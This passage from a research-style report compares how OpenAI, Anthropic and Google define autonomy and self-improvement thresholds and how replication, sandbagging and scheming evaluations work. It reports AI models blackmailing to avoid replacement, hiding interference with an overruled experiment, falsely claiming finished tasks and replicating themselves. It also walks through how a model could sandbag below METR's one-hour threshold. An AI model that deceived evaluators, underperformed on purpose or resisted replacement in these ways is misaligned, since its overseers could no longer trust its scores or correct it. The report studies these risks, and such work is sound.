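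OpenAI sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, by its effect, which must equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It can reach the upper one, Critical, either by ability, as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or by effect, if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of such a speed-up is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. It calls the ability a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one.

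OpenAI requires AI to accelerate progress by a factor of five, Anthropic requires a factor of two, and Google gives no number. If AI tripled the pace of progress at all three companies for half a year, that would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator, and Google would have to decide what "substantially" means. None of these results would depend on what the models were trying to do.

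OpenAI's research categories include long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it. Its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation most resembles power-seeking, since it lists surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, together with illegal activities that add up to severe harm. But it covers the "ability to" do these things, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". It therefore doesn't distinguish a system that copies itself because a criminal told it to from one that does so for its own ends, as an agency-based category would need to.

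Two other research categories do include a disposition. Sandbagging is the "ability and propensity" to perform differently in an evaluation than under real conditions, enough to invalidate the evaluation. Undermining safeguards is the "ability and propensity" to act against the safeguards on the model, for example by deceiving people or planting weaknesses in the code meant to contain it. A model that could do these things but never did would not fit either definition, so A and C could get different verdicts here.

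OpenAI's proposed responses to sandbagging and undermining safeguards are more limited. For sandbagging, OpenAI proposes to find a way of testing that overcomes it or else assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true score. This treats the disposition as an error in measuring ability. For undermining safeguards, OpenAI requires that the case for the safeguards hold up against whatever propensity the testers discovered, but only if the model has already reached High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI sets no level for either propensity that would trigger action by itself.

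According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches High in self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get past the sandboxes and monitors on which all its other precautions depend. The cyber thresholds therefore matter for autonomy too. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, places Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. By the company's account, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and work out attacks that use them, if it has suitable tools and access, "without a person guiding each step". The quoted phrase makes autonomy part of the cyber threshold, but it concerns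 how little help Astra needs, not what Astra would do unprompted.

OpenAI has a second set of levels in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document has three tiers for loss of control, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It introduces them as describing a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its "potential to take unsanctioned or unauthorized action". That last phrase could have introduced a disposition, as the European code allows. The tiers themselves are nearly all about ability:

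- In tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow situations where testers heavily prompt it to.
- In tier 2, it has broadly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. These include monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. One example is finding and exploiting gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", which works much like Anthropic's bracket.
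- In tier 3, it surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

The wording is ambiguous in one place. One of the tier 3 examples is a model that "avoids detection" while it carries out detailed plans, which seems to describe behavior rather than ability. The same list also includes what the model "can" acquire, so OpenAI probably meant ability throughout. Evaluators would need to know which is meant, because a model that can hide but never has would fit the example only if it describes an ability.

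### The planned rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Astra was close to the Critical cyber threshold, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

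That explanation is relevant to every threshold here that assesses ability before disposition. Checking ability first saves work if the estimate of ability is right. If the estimate is too low, nobody tests how the model tends to behave, and people discover the mistake from what the model does.

The new text does not appear to have been published by late November 2026, and the September decision on Astra still used the existing framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access", and it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. So OpenAI has given both access and disposition more weight in its decisions,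 but it has not yet published an autonomy threshold based on either.

### The variables side by side

The table sorts the current texts by what a system needs in order to qualify. It also includes the research categories for comparison, although they have no thresholds.

| Developer | Threshold or category | What it depends on | Is a disposition part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Ability, reliance and access | No. The sentence assumes a harmful goal |
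| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Ability at a given cost, or an effect on the pace of progress | No |
| Google | Stealth and Situational Awareness | Ability, and what Google can rule out | No |
| Google | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Actual use and its effect | No |
| Google | ML R&D automation level 1 | Ability at a given cost | No |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High | Effect on researchers' work | No |
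| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical | Ability, or an effect on the pace of progress | No |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, tiers 1 to 3 (mostly exploratory) | Ability | No, though one example is ambiguous |
| OpenAI | Long-range autonomy (research category) | Ability | No |
| OpenAI | Autonomous replication and adaptation (research category) | Ability | No. Instructed and self-initiated acts count alike |
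| OpenAI | Sandbagging, and undermining safeguards (research categories) | Ability and propensity | Yes, but with no threshold |

### How replication lost its place

Replication used to be more prominent in Anthropic's policy. The first version, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, and a model that crossed it automatically needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities in general, which would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought abilities at that level required the stronger safeguards. The current list of thresholds includes neither replication nor the checkpoint.

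OpenAI reached a similar position for a different reason. In April 2025 it split its earlier Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category. It argued that self-improvement needs different tests from the other two and carries a distinct and possibly irreversible risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to follow. It also argued that the threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough.

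Anthropic's reason concerned how dangerous replication is at a given level, while OpenAI's concerned how well anyone understands the danger. Neither company argued that models were unlikely to copy themselves. The change is still a loss for anyone trying to measure power-seeking, because acquiring resources and resisting shutdown are the abilities a power-seeking system would most obviously use. These abilities now appear mainly in a research category that has no threshold, though acquiring resources is also an example under OpenAI's third tier.

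Research automation became the main threshold, and for a while it also served as a proxy for misalignment. Anthropic added a research threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. Two months later it described the danger behind one of them, AI R&D-4, as "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems. If a model crossed this level, Anthropic would have to identify the misalignment risks and explain how it had dealt with them. Research ability thus triggered an inquiry into motives, even though a model can be good at research without being in a position to sabotage anything. The separate threshold for high-stakes settings fits the sabotage threat better because it includes conditions on reliance and access.

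Google, by contrast, merged misalignment, which it had treated as a separate exploratory risk domain, with machine learning research in April 2026. Stealth and situational awareness became the lower tier of the combined domain, and research automation became the upper tier. Google reasoned that research ability raises the risks from misalignment, misuse and structural causes together.

Anthropic has revised its research threshold more than once since then, and has had as much trouble applying it as wording it. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so as not to rely on that judgement alone.

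## What replication and research-automation tests measure

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer have a separate threshold for replication, but a government body has run a published replication benchmark on many models. Both companies and Google have thresholds for research automation, but most of the evidence about it comes from the companies' own records of how their staff work. Neither kind of test was designed to identify a model's goals.

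### From a threat to a list of tasks

The idea of autonomous replication and adaptation came from ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. In 2023 its researchers tested whether agents built on language models could gather resources, copy themselves and cope with new obstacles. The agents failed at enough simple tasks that the danger seemed low, but it remained unclear what level of success should cause concern.

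An early definition of the threshold described an agent in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, some money and a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The agent would cross the threshold if it could earn more than it cost to run, buy computing power with the surplus, install itself on the new machines, and keep going despite small changes in the world, such as the closure of a website it relied on. It would also need a plausible way to survive attempts to shut it down.

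Nobody can run that full test in a laboratory, so the proposal made assumptions that favour the agent. An agent would pass by going from one copy to a few, and testers would assume easy conditions for any step too dangerous or expensive to try. The proposal then replaced the threshold with short tasks that have clear results. Some were so basic that almost any agent able to replicate should manage them. Failure is therefore more informative than success, because a model that can't install a small language model on a rented server is unlikely to be able to install itself, while one that can may still fail at the later steps.

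The imagined agent starts out in the data centre, and the definition applies regardless of who put it there. According to a later METR protocol for testing autonomous abilities, the threat does not require a system to develop harmful goals, because the instigator "can perfectly well be a human actor" who steals the weights and sets the model to work.

The protocol also turns many task results into one number. It sorts tasks by how long they take a person, so that level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes and each further level covers tasks about four times as long. The tester averages the model's success rate within each level, adds up the averages to get a total L, and converts the total into a length of time:

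H = 4^L / 60

H is the model's "horizon" in hours. In one of METR's examples, a model completes every task at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. The rates add up to 3.34, and 4^3.34 is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. METR suggested that a horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely. Frontier models have since far exceeded one hour, but the formula is still useful for seeing how much a model could hide.

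### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, broke replication down more systematically. Its researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes, and worked backwards from a model spreading across the internet to what it would have to be able to do. AISI's *RepliBench* lists four abilities:

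- obtaining its own weights from the place where its developer keeps them
- installing itself on new computers
- obtaining the money or computing power to run new copies
- persistence, which means keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

AISI divided these further into 20 families of tasks. (Its summary gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a diagram.) In one family, the model must open an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must set up a copy of itself on a network of machines, and AISI then tests whether the copy can do the same. AISI runs everything inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and simulates outside services such as payment processors where possible.

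The main score is pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the score is 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a model that succeeds in only about 6.7% of single attempts scores 50%. Such a generous score suits a test meant to give early warning, but it is less suited to predicting what would happen outside the sandbox, where the first failed attempt might alert somebody.

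AISI had tested seven models when it published the benchmark in 2025. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as finding and renting a suitable server. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past more realistic defences around a model's weights.

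Scores have risen quickly on the 11 of the 20 families that AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the five strongest models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access.

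An average success rate across separate steps can mislead, because a replicating system has to complete all of them. Suppose a model gets one try at each of the four abilities and succeeds 60% of the time at each. Its chance of completing the whole chain is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A second model succeeds 95% of the time at three of them and 10% at the fourth. Its average is higher, at 74%, but its chance of completing the chain is only about 9%. AISI does not claim that passing the tests of every separate ability would guarantee successful replication.

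In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested several steps of replication in sequence. Models broke into remote computers, installed the necessary software and started working replicas, which then went on to new targets. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The later steps that held models back in 2025 may therefore no longer do so, at least on computers with the four kinds of weakness that Palisade used. These percentages don't measure how often a model would attempt to replicate.

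### The instruction to replicate

RepliBench gives the model its task as an instruction. Passing therefore shows that the model can do the task when told to, but is no evidence that it would do so on its own initiative.

Testers tell the model to copy itself because, if they left it alone on a network and it made no copies, they couldn't tell whether it was unable to or just not inclined to. The instruction gives every model the same motive, so differences in score should come from differences in ability. AISI treats a model that can't do all the component tasks as probably unable to replicate by itself, and a developer can use that result as part of an argument that the model is safe. The argument holds whatever the model's goals are, provided the model really tried.

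Success does not support the reverse argument. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a perfect score would not mean that a model would attempt replication spontaneously. The Trends Report itself is less carefully worded. It defines self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but tracks it with tasks that prompt them to. The benchmark therefore measures only the ability to replicate. As for spontaneous attempts, AISI reported in December 2025 that there was not yet evidence of them.

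When AISI introduced RepliBench, it suggested that lack of ability may keep models from escaping control more than lack of motive does. It based this on other researchers' experiments, in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights when doing so served a goal. Unlike RepliBench, those experiments let models choose whether to try.

Suppose AISI tests the three hospital systems. If each does its best, all three get the same score, because they are equally capable and have been given the same task. A stops at limits people have stated, but here people have asked for the copying without setting a limit on it. B will overstep a limit to finish a task, but doesn't need to here. C might later use the skill for its own purposes, but the scoring doesn't record that.

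### Replacing the research staff

One of the two ways a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is by being able to replace the company's research staff, and no benchmark comes close to testing that. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a prerequisite for doing original research, but a research staff also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

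One way to get that evidence is to survey staff, as Anthropic did for its February 2026 risk report. In an external review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

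Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had made the company's employees four times as productive. The post gives a low-confidence estimate of about 1.55 for "serial labor acceleration", or 1.75 for research engineering alone. A value of 1.55 means roughly that staff without AI would have to work 1.55 times as fast to get as much done. Whether the true figure is closer to 1.55 or 4 could determine whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

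### Doubling the pace

The other way to cross that threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, the usual gain in a year is 9-fold, with threefold from computing power and threefold from algorithms, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Research by AI would mostly improve the algorithms, since a company can't install chips faster than it can buy them. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one.

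The table applies this to several speed-ups. It assumes that faster labour makes algorithms improve faster in the same proportion.

| Speed-up of researchers' labour | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain in a year | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| 1.55 times | 3× | 5.5× | 16× | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
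| 4 times | 3× | 81× | 243× | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic is well short of the threshold if Redwood's estimate is right, but a true fourfold speed-up would take it past. The assumptions tend to overstate how much automation increases progress. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Researchers who write code four times as fast, for example, may spend longer waiting for their experiments to finish.

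Anthropic can also measure the pace of progress directly, by tracking how fast new models improve on an index that combines many benchmarks. The result depends on where the trend is judged to bend. When Anthropic fitted the trend up to Claude Mythos Preview with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The first increase is just short of a doubling and the second is far more than that, and there are very few models after the bend with which to tell which fit is right.

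*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, says that the upward bend was real but that Anthropic attributed it to advances by human researchers. On that reading, the bend would not count towards the threshold. The summary also lists weaknesses in the method, including that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain, and that the slope reflects the work that went into building a model, so it can't show what the model will contribute to the next one.

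By August 2026, Anthropic thought that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Even a doubling would not have settled whether the threshold had been met, because the threshold also compares progress with the fastest rate Anthropic has seen.

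### What the work records show

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. It grades the company's research work on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

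A person still writes the prompt and supervises the work that Claude "leads" on this scale, so the term doesn't mean that Claude decides what Anthropic should research. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and its accuracy depends on how well those records were graded. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk.

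OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month. *Research acceleration* (2026) says that OpenAI, by its own measurements, now has an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

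eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure is based on running time, so it would rise if an agent took twice as long to do the same job. OpenAI acknowledges that such measures are easier to collect than to interpret. It also found that its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but its computing power had grown significantly too.

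All these results are self-reported. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'. The evidence may improve if Anthropic carries out this plan. For now, nobody outside the companies can check whether a task that Anthropic graded AL4 would get the same grade at OpenAI.

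### The laboratory's part in the result

Measures based on work records depend on a laboratory's workflow as much as on the model. For example, two companies might use the same model, but one lets its agents start training runs by themselves while the other has an engineer approve every run. The first company will report that AI leads more of its research, even though the model's abilities and goals are identical.

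OpenAI's data include a case in which a rule changed the amount of work within days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its model Astra to more secure research environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allotted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, though Astra was no less capable than before, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. These experiments were done on Astra rather than by it, but a rule about where agents may work would cut the research they do in the same way.

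The work records are better evidence of a system's opportunities to do damage than of its goals. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so more of the code and experiments behind the next model pass through Claude with less human direction at each step. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Any system in that position would have many such opportunities, whether or not it was inclined to take them. Applying Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings requires this kind of information, because the threshold includes conditions on reliance and access.

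A, B and C would be equally able to replace the staff of such a laboratory, so they would get the same result on Anthropic's ability test. If the staff gave them the same work, they would also speed up progress by the same amount. The pace of research would look the same even if C were altering the next model's training data between tasks.

Counting human interventions could separate A from B and C, but it would make overstepping look like an improvement to people reading the chart. Suppose each system has to run a six-hour experiment and uses up its computing allowance after four hours. A reports this, and an engineer extends the allowance. B and C use another team's machines without asking and finish without human help. If the company counts the engineer's help as an intervention, A appears less autonomous than B and C.

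### Scores that come out too low

Equal scores can be expected only if the tests elicit each system's best performance. They may fail to do so because the testers didn't try hard enough, or because the model was unwilling to do the task or underperformed on purpose.

Elicitation is meant to keep a model from scoring low because testers set it up poorly. METR's protocol has testers improve the model's prompts, tools and training on practice tasks before the real test, and judge whether another team could rapidly and predictably do better. If so, the result is too low to rely on. In late 2024, AISI found that the best scaffolds (software that connects a model to tools and breaks up its work) raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over the best models with only minimal scaffolding. Testing with minimal scaffolding alone would have understated what the technology could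 do.

METR also has someone read the record of every run that scored below the maximum, to find out why. The reason may be something other than inability, as AISI found with RepliBench. Some models claimed to have finished a task without having done anything. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

The prediction for system A is less certain if its developer has told it never to forge documents. It may then refuse to produce a fake identity card even when a tester asks, and so score lower than B. A tester running a propensity evaluation would be looking for that refusal, but in an ability test it is an error that the tester has to remove, either by training the refusal away or by telling the model in some other way that it has permission.

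Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct for because the model is working against the measurement. The model in the earlier example, which had a horizon of 1.7 hours, could fall below METR's one-hour line by deliberately failing every level 3 task. Under METR's formula, its total would drop from 3.34 to 2.84 and its horizon to 0.85 hours, even if it did its best on all the other tasks. METR recommends checking that success rates fall as tasks get harder, so a careful tester might notice that the model failed every level 3 task but still passed 10% of the harder level 4 tasks. The model could remove that clue by failing level 4 as well.

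AISI confirmed that models can subtly sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted to, and cites evidence that they can do so on dangerous tasks while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. It has not caught a model doing so unprompted. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts of AISI's past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about intending to underperform, although a few models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The monitor could detect only intentions that a model had written down, and AISI accepts that it might have missed some sandbagging.

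Examining a model's internal activity helps somewhat in detecting sandbagging. AISI compared monitors that read a model's text with probes, which are classifiers that look for signs of sandbagging in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task with tools, both lost accuracy. AISI suspects that the monitors in particular mistook honest errors for deliberate ones, which would be easier on hard tasks because models make more errors there. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when researchers trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they told it to do badly.

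Of the three systems, only C has its own motive for sandbagging, because a high score could bring closer monitoring and less access. It might therefore deliberately fail the identity-card task that A refused. A and C would then both be scored as failing and B as passing, so the scores would give no reason to worry more about C than about A.

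## Designing a propensity evaluation

An ability test includes an instruction that gives every model the same motive. A propensity evaluation leaves that instruction out, so how often a model misbehaves depends on everything else in the setting, all of which the tester has to choose.

### The disposition and the act

"Power-seeking" is too broad to test all at once. Suppose a new model interferes with its own shutdown far less often than the old one did. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), an AISI study, points out that the new model may have less of a tendency to preserve itself, or may have become reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different results if the threat is instead a memo recommending the model's retirement, which the model could leave out of a summary without touching a shutdown procedure. Testing a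 narrowly defined disposition makes such rival explanations easier to rule out, but the result supports fewer conclusions about power-seeking in general.

The tester also needs an act that a judge can recognise in a transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues had trouble with this in a test where an employee asks an AI assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. They counted failing to send it as "unsanctioned behaviour", their term for acting against norms or people's intentions. Recent Claude models often failed to send the email when their goals conflicted with the humans', but many of them had stopped to ask the employee whether he was sure, so the count mixed possible sabotage with caution. An elaborate act such as blackmail is much harder to commit by mistake but also rarer.

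Whether a model hides an act can matter as much as the act itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which models worked as research agents at an AI company, where the project lead had overruled their objections to an experiment. Each of 12 models ran through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs but told the team every time. A count of all interference would put the two models fairly close together and miss this difference in concealment.

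### Opportunity, goals and pressure

A low rate is weak evidence of a model's restraint if the model could not have carried out the act or never noticed the chance. But if the tester makes the chance very obvious, for example by mentioning a password early in a scene, a language model may use the password simply because such details usually matter later in stories.

The assigned task also has to be possible without misconduct. Otherwise the tester measures how the model deals with an impossible task. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) required this of the 400 scenarios in *SchemeArena*, which test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what people want. They then included or removed other elements of the scenarios.

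With no long-term goal and no pressure, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone, such as a warning that the model would be replaced if it failed, added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal in the prompt raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which Ruan and colleagues quote figures.

Giving the model a goal makes misbehaviour frequent enough to study, but it also supplies part of the motive that the test is supposed to detect. One *SchemeArena* prompt gives the model the long-term goal to "establish persistent access and create dependencies" so that its deployment continues. A model that does this is following its instructions, so the prompt could make B look like C. Ruan and colleagues class settings with an explicit goal as tests of capability, but they report the rates of misbehaviour in these settings as evidence of propensity.

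The researchers' way of choosing scenarios probably exaggerated the effect too. They kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it with a goal and a hint present. Some scenarios will have passed by luck, and those would produce less scheming on a second run even if nothing changed. Part of the fall in scheming after the researchers removed the goal and the hint may therefore have come from this selection. Järviniemi and colleagues call the general error "circular analysis". They had reason to worry about it in their own work, because the first versions of their settings typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and they had to adjust the settings until some appeared.

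### An extreme scenario

The best-known test that combines a supplied goal with strong pressure is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. As *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises it, the model gets access to the emails of a fictional company. In the blackmail version, the emails reveal that an executive plans to replace the model and that he is having an affair. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) also gives the model a goal that conflicts with the company's new direction, but nobody tells the model to blackmail anyone.

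The study covered 16 models from several developers. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% in leading models that faced both a goal conflict and replacement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that models also resorted to blackmail without a goal conflict, when the replacement would have had exactly the same goal.

That variation is more informative than the high rates. A model that blackmails to protect its assigned goal resembles B, which oversteps limits to get its task done. If the replacement would pursue the same goal, the assigned goal no longer explains the blackmail. A tendency towards self-preservation would explain it, and would make the model more like C. But a tendency to continue a dramatic scene in the way the scene suggests would also explain it. The emails contain one threat and one obvious way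 to stop it, and Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario to bring the behaviour out.

Newer models mostly score much lower. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. *From 8B to Frontier*, an independent extension to 22 models, also varied the instructions, and in one condition told the model that no human would review its actions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models took the harmful action in 0% to 1% of runs under every condition. But in *TrustMI* (2026), which ran the blackmail scenario on six open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 27B blackmailed in 76% of runs and the other five never did. The smallest of those five may have scored zero because it failed to put the emails together.

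A low score is also weaker evidence once developers have trained on similar scenarios. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of declining to misbehave in scenarios that closely matched its tests, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about values to the same examples lowered the rate to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This last result is better evidence of a general change, because the conversations hardly resemble the test. Training on artificial scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

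### Realism and control conditions

More realistic settings produce much less misbehaviour. Jannes Elstner and colleagues tested agents in four such settings and found almost no scheming by default. The highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt passages the researchers wrote to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rate steeply, but passages from prompts that companies use rarely did.

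*AutoHoney* goes further and places opportunities to scheme in real production codebases. Results from these settings should apply better to ordinary use, and the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. But misbehaviour becomes rare, and real codebases differ from artificial ones in so many ways that testers who see it may not be able to tell what caused it.

Control conditions address that last problem. The tester runs two versions of a setting that differ in one respect and compares how often the behaviour occurs in each. Suppose the sitter takes the car keys on some evenings. The owners could drain the tank and leave a note saying so. If she still takes the keys just as often, she probably isn't taking them to go for a drive. Without such a comparison, a tester who sees a model resist shutdown can't tell whether the model tends towards self-preservation or has a weakness that a carefully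 built scene could exploit to produce almost any behaviour.

### Twelve factors in eleven settings

*Propensity Inference* applies this method on a large scale. Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 settings, some of them variations on the same story. In one, a model that sorts workplace messages for a chief executive can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system.

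The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently, except in a few cases where a feature didn't fit. They called six features strategic because these should matter to a system that chooses actions for their results. The other six change the instructions or background details without changing what the system stands to gain.

| Feature | What the testers varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
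|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt states a goal | Among the largest, nearly always an increase |
| Goal conflict | Whether the humans' goals differ from the model's | Among the largest, nearly always an increase |
| Threat | Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | An increase on average, but less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person will review the model's actions | Weak and inconsistent |
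| Efficacy | Whether the act would achieve anything | Small |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Instruction against misalignment | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage | Among the largest |
| Independence instruction | From acting alone to deferring to humans | Among the largest |
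| Reasoning instruction | How the model should think the task through | Mostly in the expected direction |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Differs between developers |
| Date | When the scene takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The label the model puts around its reasoning | Very small |

The study covered 23 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 628,653 runs. In each run, the testers drew the value of every feature at random. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature on the probability of an unsanctioned act:

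P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b is the baseline for a given model in a given setting, and each c is what one feature adds in the version used. The sum b + c₁ + … + c₁₂ is the logarithm of the odds of misbehaviour, so adding to it multiplies the odds. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, the odds are 1 to 9. A feature that multiplies them by 1.5 makes them 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. A second feature of the same strength brings the rate to 20%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

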